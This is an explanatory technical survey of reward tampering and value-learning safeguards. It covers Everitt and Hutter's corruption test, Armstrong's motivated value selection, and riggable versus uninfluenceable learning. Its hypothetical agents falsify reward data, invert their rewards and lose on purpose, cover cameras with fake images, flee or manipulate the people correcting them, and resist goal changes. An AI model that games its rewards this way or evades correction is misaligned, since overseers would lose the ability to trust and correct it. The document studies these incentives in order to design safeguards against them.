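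In his 2013 note on the delusion box, Hibbard gives a reason to worry less about unforeseen faults. He points out that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world will suffer serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. Similarly, an agent that could not predict what happens to its own wiring would probably make worse mistakes elsewhere. This is reasonable for loose wires, but it doesn't apply to the swapped sensor at even odds. There, the agent's forecasts are perfectly accurate, but it learns the opposite of the truth because it doesn't use them to interpret the reward.

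An opponent might also swap the sensor's wires before the game. If the chess agent doesn't know about the swap, it will forecast readings as usual, and the test will detect nothing. If it knows and still considers u₁ twice as likely as u₂, the test will exclude losing but allow the neutral board, where the swap makes no difference. If it considers u₁ and u₂ equally likely, the test will allow both losing and the neutral board. The agent would then have no reason, when choosing a single action, to stop the opponent or repair the wires.

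Most of the harm from a false belief comes from the agent's later choices, which the one-step value doesn't include. If the agent can act again, a reversed sensor can even be worth having.

### Ways to exclude more delusions

Designers could make the test stricter by applying it to each candidate separately. For every candidate u with a positive probability, the agent would have to satisfy

B(r | s, u) = C(r | s, u) for every reward r,

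where B(r | s, u) is the reading it forecasts on the supposition that u is the true utility function. A swapped sensor on the lost board would then fail at any odds. If u₁ is true, the forecast is 1, but u₁ assigns the board −1. In general, only delusions that leave every possible reward unchanged would pass. A sensor stuck at 0 on the neutral board would still be among them, because both candidates predict 0 there.

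To apply this stricter test, however, the agent needs a correct sensor model, which would make the constraint largely unnecessary.

Another option is to keep the original consistency test and add a list of forbidden delusions, beginning with reversed sensors. Abram Demski's 2018 essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* argues against such lists in general. He imagines a system that learns to build bridges using a classifier, a program trained to recognise successful bridge-building. The system could satisfy the classifier by playing a video of bridge-building to its own camera. Its designers could train the classifier to reject this trick, but they could not think of every trick in advance, especially if the system kept learning while the classifier stayed the same. Adding a list to the consistency test would bring back the same problem, because there are any number of physical ways to reverse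 a sensor, even though there is only one mathematically.

Demski considers basing the classifier on the system's model of the world instead, so that it would reject a video because there is no physical bridge. He objects that the system could learn to aim for whatever people had labelled as bridges in its training examples, a goal that fits those examples at least as well as the intended one. He tentatively suggests that people also judge made-up cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is evaluating bridges. The chess agent's designers could similarly describe a lost board and state its value without relying on the reward sensor. For this to work in general, people would have to understand the hypotheses the system is considering, and Demski regards explaining them as a separate hard problem.

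Checking an action's effects afterward could catch some that the agent failed to predict. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes such a check for a related problem, in which an agent makes people easier to please. The agent uses its model of the world to estimate how people would value the same course of events before its action and at later times. If the action has raised those values, the agent records the action's value as 0. It predicts the value of new actions from these records, so it should learn to avoid actions like that one.

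Hibbard gives three versions of the condition. In the strictest, the action must not have raised the values at any later time. The second requires only that the average change is not positive, and the third only that the changes show no upward trend. All three concern changes in people, so designers would have to adapt them to sensors. They also rule out only increases, but a reversed sensor can just as easily make a state look worse than it is.

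Whether the agent avoids harmful actions in future depends on how well it generalises from past ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would avoid them, but thought it might be possible to estimate the probability. He expected practical AI systems to rely on statistical learning, so safety claims about them might have to rest on levels of confidence instead of proofs.

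## Constraints on learning over many steps

Everitt and Hutter proved their no-wireheading theorem for an agent that makes a single choice. If the agent acts repeatedly, what it learns from one action determines which utility function it pursues afterward, and it can take this into account when planning. It can use Dewey's formula for value learners to evaluate a whole *policy* π, which picks an action for every possible history. The agent's final beliefs about utility determine how it scores a history, and its beliefs along the way affect which histories occur, because it uses them to choose later actions.

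This can change the agent's behaviour even if its sensors always work. Suppose the chess agent, which gives u₁ a probability of 2/3 and u₂ a probability of 1/3, plays three games and adds up their utilities. Heading for the neutral board every time is worth 0. Losing the first game is worth −1/3 by itself, but the agent learns from the reward which candidate is true. If it is u₂, the agent can lose the other two games for a utility of 1 each, and if it is u₁, the agent can go back to the neutral board. The whole plan is worth −1/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 1/3, which is more than 0, so the agent loses the first game.

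In 2016, Everitt and Hutter left open how to extend their constraint to many steps. The simplest extension would apply the consistency test before every action. Each permitted action keeps the average of the agent's possible later beliefs equal to its present belief, so the average belief at the end of the run would also equal the belief at the start. How useful this constraint is therefore depends on what keeping the average fixed can prevent.

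### Motivated value selection

Armstrong uses the term *motivated value selection* for an agent's manipulation of the process that gives it its values. An agent that learns by asking people questions could manipulate this process by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or asking leading questions. It could also exploit the way people respond differently to similar cases, such as diverting a train toward one person and pushing that person in front of it (the trolley problem). In extreme cases, the agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

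Armstrong's cake-or-death agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. If the agent judges the future by its later beliefs, it will ask which function is correct, but Armstrong describes a second version of the problem in which judging this way isn't enough.

Suppose the agent has worked out that people will answer "cake" if it asks. After asking, it would be certain of the cake function and would bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it still gives each function a probability of 0.5 and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore prefers not to ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would sacrifice up to 1.5 in utility to get the answer.

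The agent knows what it will believe after asking but doesn't believe it yet. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle* says, roughly, that an agent that knows its future probabilities should adopt them now. Armstrong's *conservation of expected ethics* is a version of this for values, stated in terms of averages. For every candidate u and every action a,

E[C_later(u) | a] = C(u).

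An agent that knows people will say "cake" must then already be certain of the cake function, so it gains nothing by not asking.

Armstrong then shows that this principle isn't sufficient. In his counterexample, the agent can make three of whichever option is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will learn which is which before it acts. If it doesn't ask about values, it will make three of the easy option, for a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it does ask, a reliable source will say that the hard option is the right one, and the agent will make one of those, for a utility of 1. It therefore again prefers not to ask.

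Asking doesn't change the agent's average belief in this example. Cake and death are equally likely to be the hard option, so the average belief in each stays at 0.5. But asking does change what the agent will believe given a particular fact. If cake is easy, asking lowers its belief in the cake function from 0.5 to 0, and if cake is hard, asking raises it to 1. Armstrong therefore strengthens the principle. For every fact f,

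E[C_later(u | f) | a] = C(u | f).

The agent must now believe that the easy option is wrong whether or not it asks. It will choose the hard option either way, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

Armstrong believed that the stronger condition was new, but he didn't know how to design an agent that satisfied it. He also suspected that it might be too strong to be useful unless designers limited which facts it covered. Under the condition, an agent wants to learn about values only to make better decisions. Designers might want to add a separate desire to learn about values, at least early on, but the agent would then no longer be neutral about what it learns. For example, an agent that valued being sure of its values might avoid someone with a contrary opinion because the conversation could make it less sure.

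### The corruption test

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter turned the averaged principle into a test for policies. In their agent, a *reward predictor* learns a reward function from data that people supply, such as demonstrations or stated preferences. A planner then looks for a policy that will score well according to the predictor, taking into account how future data will change the predictor's scores.

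This gives the planner a reason to falsify the data. In the report's example, the predictor works like a database that stores a reward for each course of events and returns the latest entry. Every true reward is below 1/2. One policy leaves the data alone, while another adds an entry at every step that gives the current course of events a reward of 1. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the first policy is worth at most 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 and the second is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

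The *corruption test* permits a policy π only if, for every candidate reward function R,

C(R | h_t) = Σ_{h_k} B(h_k | h_t, π) · C(R | h_k).

Here B is the planner's forecast, C is the predictor's belief, h_t is the history so far, and h_k is a possible longer history. The left-hand side is the predictor's current belief in R. The right-hand side is its expected later belief in R, under the planner's forecast, if the agent follows π. A policy that feeds the predictor false rewards would typically violate the constraint, because it would raise the expected belief in some reward function that gives high rewards.

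#### What the theorem proves

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two kinds of incentive for an agent to corrupt data. The incentive is *direct* if the agent corrupts data to mislead the predictor into giving high rewards. Any other incentive is *indirect*, as when a robot damages a data cable by taking a shortcut.

To isolate the direct incentive, their theorem compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, but different data. Let x be a future sequence of actions and observations, d the data received so far, and d′ the data still to come. The theorem assumes that, for every R and every x,

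C(R | d) = Σ_{d′} B(d′ | h_t, x, π) · C(R | d, d′).

If both policies satisfy this condition, the agent values them equally. The proof resembles the one for a single step. The expected reward from a policy at any future time is

Σ_x B(x | h_t, π) · Σ_R [Σ_{d′} B(d′ | h_t, x, π) · C(R | d, d′)] · R(x).

The expression in square brackets equals C(R | d), so the future data disappear from the formula. Both policies give each x the same probability, so they have the same value. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to corrupt the data, though it may still have an indirect one.

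The theorem's condition is stricter than the corruption test because it must hold separately for each sequence of actions and observations, while the corruption test averages over everything that might happen. Cases like Armstrong's counterexample therefore violate the condition. If a source always names the hard option as the right one, then once the agent observes that cake is easy, the expected belief in the cake function is 0 instead of 0.5.

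But the condition also excludes some honest learning. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether to bake a chocolate or a lemon cake, considers both answers equally likely, and bakes whichever cake the owner names. Its average later belief in chocolate is 0.5, so the plan passes the corruption test. If x includes baking a chocolate cake, though, the owner must have said "chocolate", and the average belief in chocolate given x is therefore 1. The theorem doesn't cover this plan, even though the robot's designers would want the robot to follow it.

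#### When no policy passes

Everitt and Hutter warned that every policy may fail the corruption test if the planner can perfectly predict what the predictor will come to believe. Suppose the predictor gives chocolate a probability of 0.5, but the planner knows that the owner will phone tomorrow and ask for chocolate. Any policy that lets the call through then has an expected later belief of 1 and fails. If the robot can block the call, doing so keeps the belief at 0.5 and passes the test.

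They suggest replacing the current belief in the test with the belief expected under some default policy, an idea they credit to then-unpublished work by Armstrong, Pedro Ortega and Jan Leike. If the default is to do nothing, the owner will phone and the expected belief is 1. The test then permits policies that let the call through and excludes those that block it.

However, the result now depends on the default. In the second version of cake or death, where the agent knows people will answer "cake", the agent may ask but may not stay silent if the default is to ask. If the default is to stay silent, the reverse is true. To choose between these defaults, designers have to decide whether the agent should ask, which the test was supposed to help determine.

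A 2019 paper superseded the report. The 2021 version of that paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues), proposes using a learning process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does. It calls such processes *uninfluenceable*, a term from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In *Pitfalls*, however, a process with the same expected output is only *unriggable*, which is a weaker property.

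### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines a learning process ρ by the probabilities P(R | h_n, ρ) that it gives to reward functions after a complete history h_n. Weighting the functions by these probabilities gives an average reward function, e_ρ(h_n). A process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history h_m, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy π:

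Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | h_m, π) · e_ρ(h_n) does not depend on π.

Otherwise, the process is *riggable*. Unlike the corruption test, this definition compares policies with one another, so it doesn't need a starting belief or a default policy.

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, or how probable each one is. The agent's history then serves only to show it which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment μ a set of probabilities over reward functions, such that

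P(R | h_n, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h_n).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's policy can affect what the agent learns about the environment, but by conservation of expected evidence it can't change the average of the agent's later beliefs about μ. The average reward function therefore can't depend on the policy.

#### The child who asks for career advice

The paper illustrates these definitions with a child who is choosing between becoming a banker and a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. The banker's reward function, R_B, is easier to satisfy, so it gives the child 10, while the doctor's, R_D, gives 1. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes the parents will say.

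| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with each career equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

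If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can discover it by asking either parent.

If their answers are independent, the child still can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the parents determines which career is right. Consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of R_B. This environment is still possible at that point, so the rule η must give R_B a probability of 1 in it. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", η must give R_D a probability of 1 in this environment for the same reason. η can't do both, so the process is influenceable.

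If the child already knows what each parent will answer, it learns nothing by asking and chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask its mother, because that is worth 10 and asking its father is worth 1. The corruption test can exclude every policy, and it does so here if the child starts with a belief of 1/2 in each career. Asking either parent will move that belief to a known extreme, so both choices fail.

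### Accepting a loss under every reward function

A riggable learner may even choose an action that is certainly worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows both parents' answers, as before, but asking the mother now has a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Function the child adopts | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
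| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 more under either reward function. But the child scores each action by the reward function it will have after asking, so it asks its mother. It would ask her for any penalty below 9.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Conversely, if a process is riggable, its reward functions can be replaced, without changing the structure of the learning process, so that the best policy does make one. A riggable process may therefore happen to work well with one set of reward functions and fail badly with another.

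### Adjusting the rewards instead

Designers can also leave the agent free to choose its actions and adjust its rewards so that it gains nothing by steering what it learns. Armstrong proposed this in 2015 for an agent that maximises one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. Apart from a constant, its utility function after the switch is

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

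Suppose the agent expects to get 4 from v if it switches and 10 from u if it doesn't. After the switch, the adjusted function has an expected value of 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, so the agent has no reason to seek or resist the signal. To make "no switch" a real possibility, Armstrong gives the signal a tiny chance of failing permanently.

Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely to maximise u before the switch and purely to maximise v afterward. Before the switch, the agent will sacrifice any amount of v for the slightest gain in u, because the adjustment cancels the loss. He regards this as a necessary, though perhaps undesirable, consequence of indifference.

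*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* applies a similar adjustment to any riggable process. Designers choose a default policy and calculate its expected reward function. If another action would change that expectation, they add the difference back to whatever function the agent learns. Suppose a child's default is to ask its mother, who will say "banker", so the expected function is R_B. If the child asks its father, who will say "doctor", the adjustment is R_B − R_D. The child then ends up with R_D + (R_B − R_D) = R_B, the same as if it had asked its mother.

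The adjustment can also produce goals that nobody proposed. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker", but the father is equally likely to say either. If the child asks its father, the expected function is (R_B + R_D) / 2, so the adjustment is (R_B − R_D) / 2. If he says "banker", the child adopts

R_B + (R_B − R_D) / 2 = 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D.

The child now counts any success as a doctor against itself, although neither parent suggested that it should.

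### How close unriggable comes to uninfluenceable

Similar functions appear in a theorem that partly reverses the implication from uninfluenceable to unriggable. The paper proves that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. The second process may need a larger set of possible environments, but the probabilities of the agent's observations stay the same. Both processes have the same best policies, because the choices of an agent that maximises expected reward depend only on the average reward function.

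The parents who answer independently show what this equivalence involves. The following rule makes the right reward function depend only on what the two parents would say:

| Mother's and father's answers | Reward function | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Banker, banker | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| Banker, doctor | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| Doctor, banker | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| Doctor, doctor | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

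If the mother says "banker", the first two rows are equally likely. Their average is R_B, which the child would have learned under the original rule, and it is worth (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10. If she says "doctor", the last two rows average to R_D, worth 1.

The child behaves as if it were discovering a fact about its parents, but that fact concerns goals other than R_B and R_D, the two it was choosing between under the original rule. Neither of those is the right function in any row of the table. The theorem therefore shows that an observer could interpret an unriggable learner's behaviour as discovery, but not that the learner discovers what its designers intended.

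### The coin-flip chess game

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives an example in which this difference does serious harm. A coin decides which side the agent plays in a game of chess. If it lands heads, the agent plays White and gets the reward function R_W, which is 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays Black and gets R_B, which here is 1 − R_W. Before the toss, the agent may choose to invert the rewards, which swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

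| Coin | Reward function if left alone | Reward function if inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent plays White | R_W, so it should win | R_B, so it should lose |
| Tails, agent plays Black | R_B, so it should win | R_W, so it should lose |

The agent gets each function with probability 1/2 whether or not it inverts them, so the process is unriggable. But losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Ignoring draws, suppose the agent can win 30% of its games against this opponent and can lose whenever it likes. Leaving the rewards alone is then worth 0.3 and inverting them is worth 1, so the agent inverts them and loses on purpose.

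In the one-step model, an agent that gave u₁ and u₂ equal probability could also reverse its sensor and still pass the consistency test, but it gained nothing by doing so. Here it gains because it acts again after the reversal. Its average belief determines how often it gets each reward function, but not which side it will be playing when it does. The reversal would also pass the corruption test, since the expected later belief in each function equals the current belief of 1/2. A constraint on expected beliefs therefore doesn't stop an agent from reversing what it learns.

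The game also shows why Everitt and Hutter's proof needs more than the corruption test. Two policies can both lose every game, one leaving the rewards alone and the other inverting them, which counts here as corrupting the data. The moves and observations have the same probabilities under both policies, and both pass the test. Yet the first policy is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, so the agent has a direct incentive to corrupt the data. The theorem's stricter condition would exclude both inverting the rewards and leaving them alone, because either way the agent can tell from the side it plays which function it has.

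Armstrong's stronger principle does distinguish between the two policies. Suppose the agent currently believes that R_W will be the right function if the coin lands heads. Leaving the rewards alone preserves that belief, while inverting them replaces it with certainty in R_B. An uninfluenceable process would also prevent the reversal, provided the agent can't affect how the coin lands, because the same toss can't make both functions right.

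Such a process is hard to combine with continued human control. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to decide a great deal in advance. Even for the child's simple rule, they would have to define what counts as a parent and as asking.

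## Learning a reward function from data the agent cannot steer

The corruption test forbids policies that would exploit the agent's learning rule, without changing the rule itself. Designers can instead allow any policy and change which data the agent uses to score its plans. If data the agent could falsify don't affect the score, the agent gains nothing by falsifying them.

This works only if the agent doesn't maximise a reward signal. If it maximises the rewards from the reward predictor in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, it will have an incentive to replace the predictor with one that always outputs the maximum. Training the predictor to punish this doesn't help, because the hacked reward overrides the punishment. The agent must therefore simulate what would happen under each plan and apply a reward function to the simulated events, so that a plan to hack the signal doesn't score higher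 because of the rewards the signal would later show. The simulation also contains future data, and the designers have to decide whether the reward function should learn from that data before it scores the plan.

### Four ways to score a plan

Let x be a complete course of actions and observations, d the data received so far, and d′ the data still to come. RP(x | d) is the reward that the predictor assigns to x after learning from d. Everitt and Hutter define four scores:

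- *Stationary*, which uses today's reward function: RP(x | d).
- *Dynamic*, which uses the reward function that future data will produce: RP(x | d, d′).
- *Integrated Bayesian*, which uses the agent's own beliefs about the true reward function R: Σ_R B(R | x, d, d′) · R(x).
- *Counterfactual*, which uses the data d̃ that the agent would have received if it had followed a fixed default policy from the start: Σ_d̃ B(d̃ | x, d, d′, default) · RP(x | d̃).

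In the last two formulas, B is a single set of beliefs that covers both the world and the data people supply.

| Score | Gains by misleading the predictor | Keeps to its plans | Response to correction | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | No, if it ignores how its goal will change | No | Tolerates it if it ignores the change, otherwise resists | None |
| Dynamic | Yes | Yes | Seeks whatever data raise its score | Simulating future data |
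| Integrated Bayesian | No | Yes | Seeks data it considers informative | Full Bayesian reasoning, which is often infeasible |
| Counterfactual | No | Yes | Seeks evidence about what people would have said | A second simulation, and training the predictor on it |

An example from the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues shows the difference. A robot can carry rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user values each kind of object at either 1 or −1, but the robot doesn't know which. It can ask an expert, who knows the right values, or a fool, who always gives both kinds a value of 1. The predictor believes whichever one the robot asks.

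Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach, and each is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. A robot that asks the expert will carry only the objects worth 1, for an expected reward of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If it asks the fool and believes the answer, it will carry both and expect a reward of 2, although their true expected value is 0.

| Score | Value of asking the expert | Value of asking the fool |
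|---|---|---|
| Stationary, before any feedback | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Bayesian | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, if the default policy can reach only the expert | 1 | 0 |

The robot with the dynamic score asks the fool. The stationary robot has no preference, because its reward function assigns both objects 0 until it gets feedback. Everitt and colleagues expect it to wander until it meets the expert or the fool by chance, so its designers have to make sure it is much more likely to meet the expert.

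#### Scoring by future data

The earlier example of a predictor that works like a database shows how much an agent with the dynamic score can gain by adding false entries. With true rewards below 1/2, false rewards of 1 and a discount factor of γ, leaving the data alone is worth at most

1/2 · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 / (2(1 − γ)).

Adding the false entries is worth 1 / (1 − γ). Corruption therefore more than doubles the value of the plan for any γ, so making the agent more short-sighted doesn't remove the incentive. A slower learning rate might reduce the gain from corruption, but the predictor would also learn more slowly from people's corrections.

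With the stationary score, the agent gains nothing by adding the same false entries, because it scores the whole plan using the database as it stands today. An integrated Bayesian agent would know that it had written the entries itself and would learn nothing from them.

#### Scoring by today's reward function

The stationary score needs the least computation, but the agent's goal changes whenever new data arrive. If the agent takes this into account when it plans, it will try to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues imagine the expert and the fool chasing the robot to give it feedback. The robot initially runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it adopts that person's values and flees only from the other.

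Designers can avoid this by having the agent plan as though its reward function will never change. The agent then has no reason to resist correction, but no reason to seek it either. Suppose it has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward predictor hasn't learned this yet. It may begin a theft and stop only when people notice and supply the missing data. An agent with the dynamic score might never begin the theft, because it would foresee the correction.

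The stationary score removes only the direct incentive to corrupt data, so an agent can still get stuck after corrupting data by accident. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, taking an action has the side effect of adding a data entry that assigns the maximum reward to taking it again. The agent may then repeat the action forever, because its current reward function is now based on the corrupted data. People can prevent this by supplying data beforehand that give the action a reward of 0, but an even more corrupting action could overwrite those data.

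#### Scoring by the agent's own beliefs

An integrated Bayesian agent has no direct incentive to corrupt data because it uses the same beliefs to predict the data and to interpret them. The expected reward from a policy π is

Σ_{x,d′} B(x, d′ | d, π) · Σ_R B(R | x, d, d′) · R(x) = Σ_{x,R} B(x, R | d, π) · R(x).

The future data drop out because the sum over d′ adds up the probabilities of all the data that could accompany a given x and R. Data affect the value only by helping the agent choose actions that suit the true reward function. An agent that corrupted its data would usually have less information for that choice.

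Everitt and Hutter's proof that there is no direct incentive again compares two policies that differ only in the data they produce. They call this comparison somewhat contrived, because an agent with better data would normally act differently. They also say that honest data are often more informative than corrupted data, but may not always be.

The design's main difficulty is practical, because designers have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible reward function, including when the agent has tampered with the feedback. The agent can't learn these probabilities from experience because it never observes the true reward function. If it wrongly assumes the fool is as reliable as the expert, it may ask both and average their answers.

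A common assumption is that people usually choose actions that serve their goals. This lets the agent interpret what people do, but doesn't describe data that the agent has falsified. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its assumptions about feedback, so that its designers can correct them later. The agent would then plan as if those assumptions were fixed.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

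Everitt and colleagues analyse these designs with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions affect the quantities it maximises. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the maximised quantities, such as rewards, and circles for anything else. A solid arrow shows that one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it.

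An agent may have an incentive to control any variable that lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent can benefit only from making the variable more informative. For example, a weather forecast affects a walker's comfort only through the decision to take an umbrella, so the walker wants an accurate forecast and gains nothing from a falsely sunny one.

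The diagrams let designers check a proposal before anyone can build it, because they show what a fully capable agent would have reason to do. The behaviour of a real system will also depend on its training algorithm, its training data and chance. A diagram can also be wrong if it omits an arrow for an influence that exists in the world.

#### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish *reward tampering*, in which an agent changes the process that computes its reward, from *reward gaming*, in which it exploits a mistake in that process without changing it. Their model has an intended reward function Θ* and an implemented one Θ_t, which can change from step to step. In state S_t, the agent observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), while the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ*). The designers also list the conditions under which the reward function is supposed to operate, which might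 require that the agent neither change the reward function's settings nor avoid the person who corrects them.

The physical layout alone therefore doesn't determine whether an action is tampering. Someone must first identify a part of the world as the reward function and say how it is meant to be used.

In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds example, the user wants diamonds but the implemented function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function. The robot can also walk over two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1.

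| How the robot evaluates plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will observe | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything |
| By its current function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and the two tiles, and collects rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or tamper, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| By its beliefs about the intended function | Visits the user as soon as possible, then follows the intended function |
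| By the function the user would have set under a default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

A robot that maximises observed reward has the following path in its diagram, where A₁ is its first action:

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

The agent can raise the reward R₂ by changing the reward function. To remove this path, designers can use *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying agents. At step k, the agent maximises Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t). All later rewards then depend on the function's current settings, Θ_k, which the agent can no longer affect because they were in place before it acted.

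But if the agent allows for later changes in its goal, another path remains:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

Here the agent's later self chooses A₂, and it will pursue a different goal if Θ₂ changes. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its reward function. If an agent ignores later changes to its reward function, it plans as if there were no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, so it has no reason to preserve or change the function.

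That indifference can also be harmful, because if the shortest route crosses the two tiles, the robot will walk over them and reverse its own goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the training method may affect which kind of agent designers get. *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best action will follow, may naturally ignore later changes. Some versions of *SARSA*, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally allow for them.

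Even an agent that ignores later changes may tamper if its reward function affects the world directly. For example, it might change the function to persuade others that it will cooperate with them. The result for agents that allow for later changes also assumes that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, an agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues say these assumptions may not fully hold in many real settings.

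Planning with a model of the world doesn't by itself remove the incentive. Many agents learn to predict rewards from the reward signal, so an agent that walks over the two tiles by accident may learn that doing so leads to high rewards, and then plan to do it again. To avoid this, the agent must apply the current reward function directly to its predicted states, without learning a separate model of the signal.

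#### Learning the intended function

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents whose rewards depend directly on Θ*. The agent's actions can't change Θ*, so there is no path on which to tamper with it. The user's data D₂ can affect rewards only through the agent's decisions:

D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃.

The agent therefore has an incentive to make the data as informative as possible. This is better than an incentive to falsify the data, but it could still lead the agent to forcefully interrogate the user about their preferences.

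The 2019 version of the paper treats feedback tampering as a separate problem. The 2021 version classes it as reward-function tampering, by treating a reward function that people keep updating as the output of a learning process. Neither version lists the corruption test as a solution. The 2021 version keeps only the idea behind the test, as a property that designers have to build into the learning process.

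#### Tampering with the input

An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and falsify the function's input, which Everitt and colleagues call *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function). In their example, the robot and its reward function share a camera that sees only the nine squares around the robot. The robot can cover the camera with pictures of diamonds, so that the goal area appears full of them. Because this also blocks its own view, the robot should first memorise the route.

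Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this. If Θ^O is the condition of the camera and O is what it shows, the path is

A₁ → Θ₂^O → O₂ → R₂,

which doesn't involve changing the reward function. The solution is Hibbard's, to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of its observations. The camera can then affect rewards only through the agent's own decisions, so the robot has no reason to cover it except to make its observations more informative.

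The agent must score a plan using its current beliefs about the states the plan would lead to. If it used the beliefs it would hold later, it could gain by deceiving its future self. Designers also have to work out which parts of the agent's internal representation stand for real diamonds and which stand for pictures of diamonds, and that representation may keep changing.

The user can help by continuing to supply data. If the robot covers its camera with diamonds, the user can tell the predictor that this is bad, and the predictor can learn to reward it less. Everitt and Hutter expect this to reduce the incentive to falsify observations as long as the agent doesn't control the user's data. How much it helps depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how easily the agent can find a new way to fool it.

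### Learning what would have happened

The counterfactual design does not require designers to specify how people's feedback relates to their true reward function, provided the agent can learn what causes people to give that feedback. In a related proposal from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people write down their values and hide them in an envelope, and the agent has to work out what they wrote.

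*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also uses envelopes to explain the idea. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise one of the following:

- The reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change this.
- The reward function that will be in the envelope an hour from now. The agent can replace it with one that is easy to satisfy.
- The reward function that someone would have written in the next hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so tells it nothing about what the person would have written.

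The third instruction turns a learning process that the agent could steer into one that it can't. In general, let ρ be any learning process and π a default policy. For each possible environment μ, the new process assigns a reward function R the probability

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π, μ) · P(R | h_n, ρ).

The formula averages what the original process would learn from each complete history h_n that the default policy might produce in that environment. The result depends only on the environment and the default policy, not on the agent's actual policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

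In the coin-flip chess game, for example, the default could be to leave the rewards alone. With that default, if the coin lands heads, the agent's reward function is R_W even if the agent inverts the rewards. It can no longer succeed by losing on purpose, so it has to play to win.

The design also settles what to do when the child's parents might disagree. If the default is to ask the mother, her answer determines the right career. The child can still ask its father, but should change its beliefs only if his answer is evidence of what she would say.

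#### The gridworld experiment

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* tests this on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts between its parents, one square from its father and two from its mother. The money is one move north of the start and the stethoscope is one move south. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's. Each move subtracts 0.1 under both functions.

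The *standard* agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it gives each reward function a probability of 1/2. The *counterfactual* agent uses the default policy of going straight to the mother, so it tries to satisfy whichever function she would name. The paper treats her answer as correct and compares the two agents against it.

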